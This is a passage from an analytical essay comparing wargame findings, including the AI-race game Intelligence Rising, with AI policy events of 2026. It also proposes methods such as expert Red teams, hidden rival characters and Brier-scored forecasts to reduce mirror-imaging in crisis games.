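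Industry leaders also called for a slowdown, but their promises show that trust was still lacking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. ANI reports that OpenAI's chief executive agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but it could lose its position if it slowed down alone.

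Anthropic had already made its restraint depend on its rivals. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. ETV Bharat (September 2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that month that the industry didn't need to slow down, though he also said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

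Governments sent equally mixed signals. On 25 September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China along with the channel for AI incidents. The next day, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News (September 2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. Beijing used a plainer name for the talks, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026).

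A month earlier, CNAS (2026) had argued that rivalry between the two countries and their need for some coordination would remain in constant tension, and that officials should manage that tension instead of trying to resolve it. What happened in September fits that description well. CNAS sets out four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it, but warns that the phases may blur if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. Each government would then have to guess how close the other was to AGI, as well as how it would behave.

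These events support some of Intelligence Rising's findings. A race and a search for agreement did happen together, though so far the two governments have agreed only to talk. An unexpected crisis did interrupt AI development, but not dramatically. The companies' decisions to stop their own training are harder to compare with the game. They aren't among the main themes the designers summarised, but the game had a place for them because players could represent companies, so it would be unfair to call this an omission.

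| Finding | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| American officials hold back from using nuclear weapons | Cold War games | Hit, though an easy one |
| Confidence in hacking leads to attacks on a rival's nuclear forces | Schneider and colleagues | Untested |
| A known weakness leads governments to delegate or automate launches | Schneider and colleagues | Untested |
| American officers avoid air strikes after losing a drone | Lin-Greenberg | Hit |
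| American officers want air strikes after losing a crew | Lin-Greenberg | Untested |
| Companies and states race despite the danger | Intelligence Rising | Hit, though the game assumed a race |
| Rivals seek agreements while they race | Intelligence Rising | Hit |
| Those agreements come under strain | Intelligence Rising | Untested |
| A sudden crisis changes the course of AI development | Intelligence Rising | Hit, on a small scale |
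| States' behaviour after they deploy AGI | Tsunami | Untested |

### Reducing the error

Organisers can have regional experts play the rival, since they know its history and institutions and are less likely to assume that a foreign leader thinks like an American. These experts can still misjudge the rival's restraint. At Brookings, specialists on Iran played the Iranian side and expected Iran to disrupt the Strait of Hormuz in circumstances where, in June 2025, it did not. Specialists who trained together or read the same reports may share a mistake. Organisers could recruit two Red teams that disagree about the rival, for instance one that sees its leaders as mainly concerned with survival and one that sees them as ideologues, and run the same crisis with both.

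Free play, in which people decide the rival's moves as the crisis develops, would reveal misreadings that a script hides. But it makes games harder to compare and needs the kind of adjudication that Lin-Greenberg wanted to avoid. With little extra work, he could have gotten part of the benefit by giving each team's plan to two new groups playing Katunia and asking how they understood it and what they would do. With seven plans, he would have had 14 reactions, enough to learn whether a strike on one missile site looks as limited to the side being hit as it does to the attacker. Language models could also play the rival, but they would introduce their own assumptions.

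Organisers can also give the rival one of several possible characters without telling the players which. Suppose a cautious rival holds back after a provocation 80% of the time and an opportunistic one 30% of the time, and a team initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the rival holds back once, the probability that it is cautious rises from 50% to 73%, and if it holds back again, to 88%. Holding back once is therefore modest evidence of caution, and a team that treats it as proof makes roughly the same mistake as expecting Iran in 2026 to act as it had in June 2025.

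A rival's character shouldn't be completely fixed. It may be cautious until somebody threatens its survival, and then take risks because it has nothing left to lose. A useful briefing for the Red team would state what would make it abandon restraint, and the Blue team would have to find this out through questions, signals or mistakes.

Asking players to write down what they expect the other side to do takes less effort than any of these. Before each move, every team would give a probability for each of the rival's main options, and the organisers would compare these with what the rival did. Payne's AI players forecast their opponent's next move on every turn, and human players could do the same in a few minutes.

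The organisers would score the answers with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. For each option, they take the difference between the probability and what happened (1 for the option that occurred, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the results. Lower scores are better. If a team gives 70% to the rival holding back, 20% to a limited strike and 10% to a major attack, and the rival launches a limited strike, the team scores 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01, or 1.14. A team with no idea that gave each option one-third would have scored better, at 0.67, because it put less confidence in the wrong outcome.

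Good scores can mislead when colleagues play both sides, because they may predict each other well only by thinking alike. To check, organisers could have the same Blue players face a Red team of colleagues in one crisis and a Red team of regional specialists in another, assigning the order and the crises at random. If Blue predicted its colleagues well and the specialists badly, the gap would be a rough measure of mirror-imaging. The specialists are still only stand-ins for the real government, so organisers should keep the forecasts and compare them with what that government does if a similar crisis occurs. Senior officials may not want others to see how badly they did, so it would help to publish the forecasts by team, without names.
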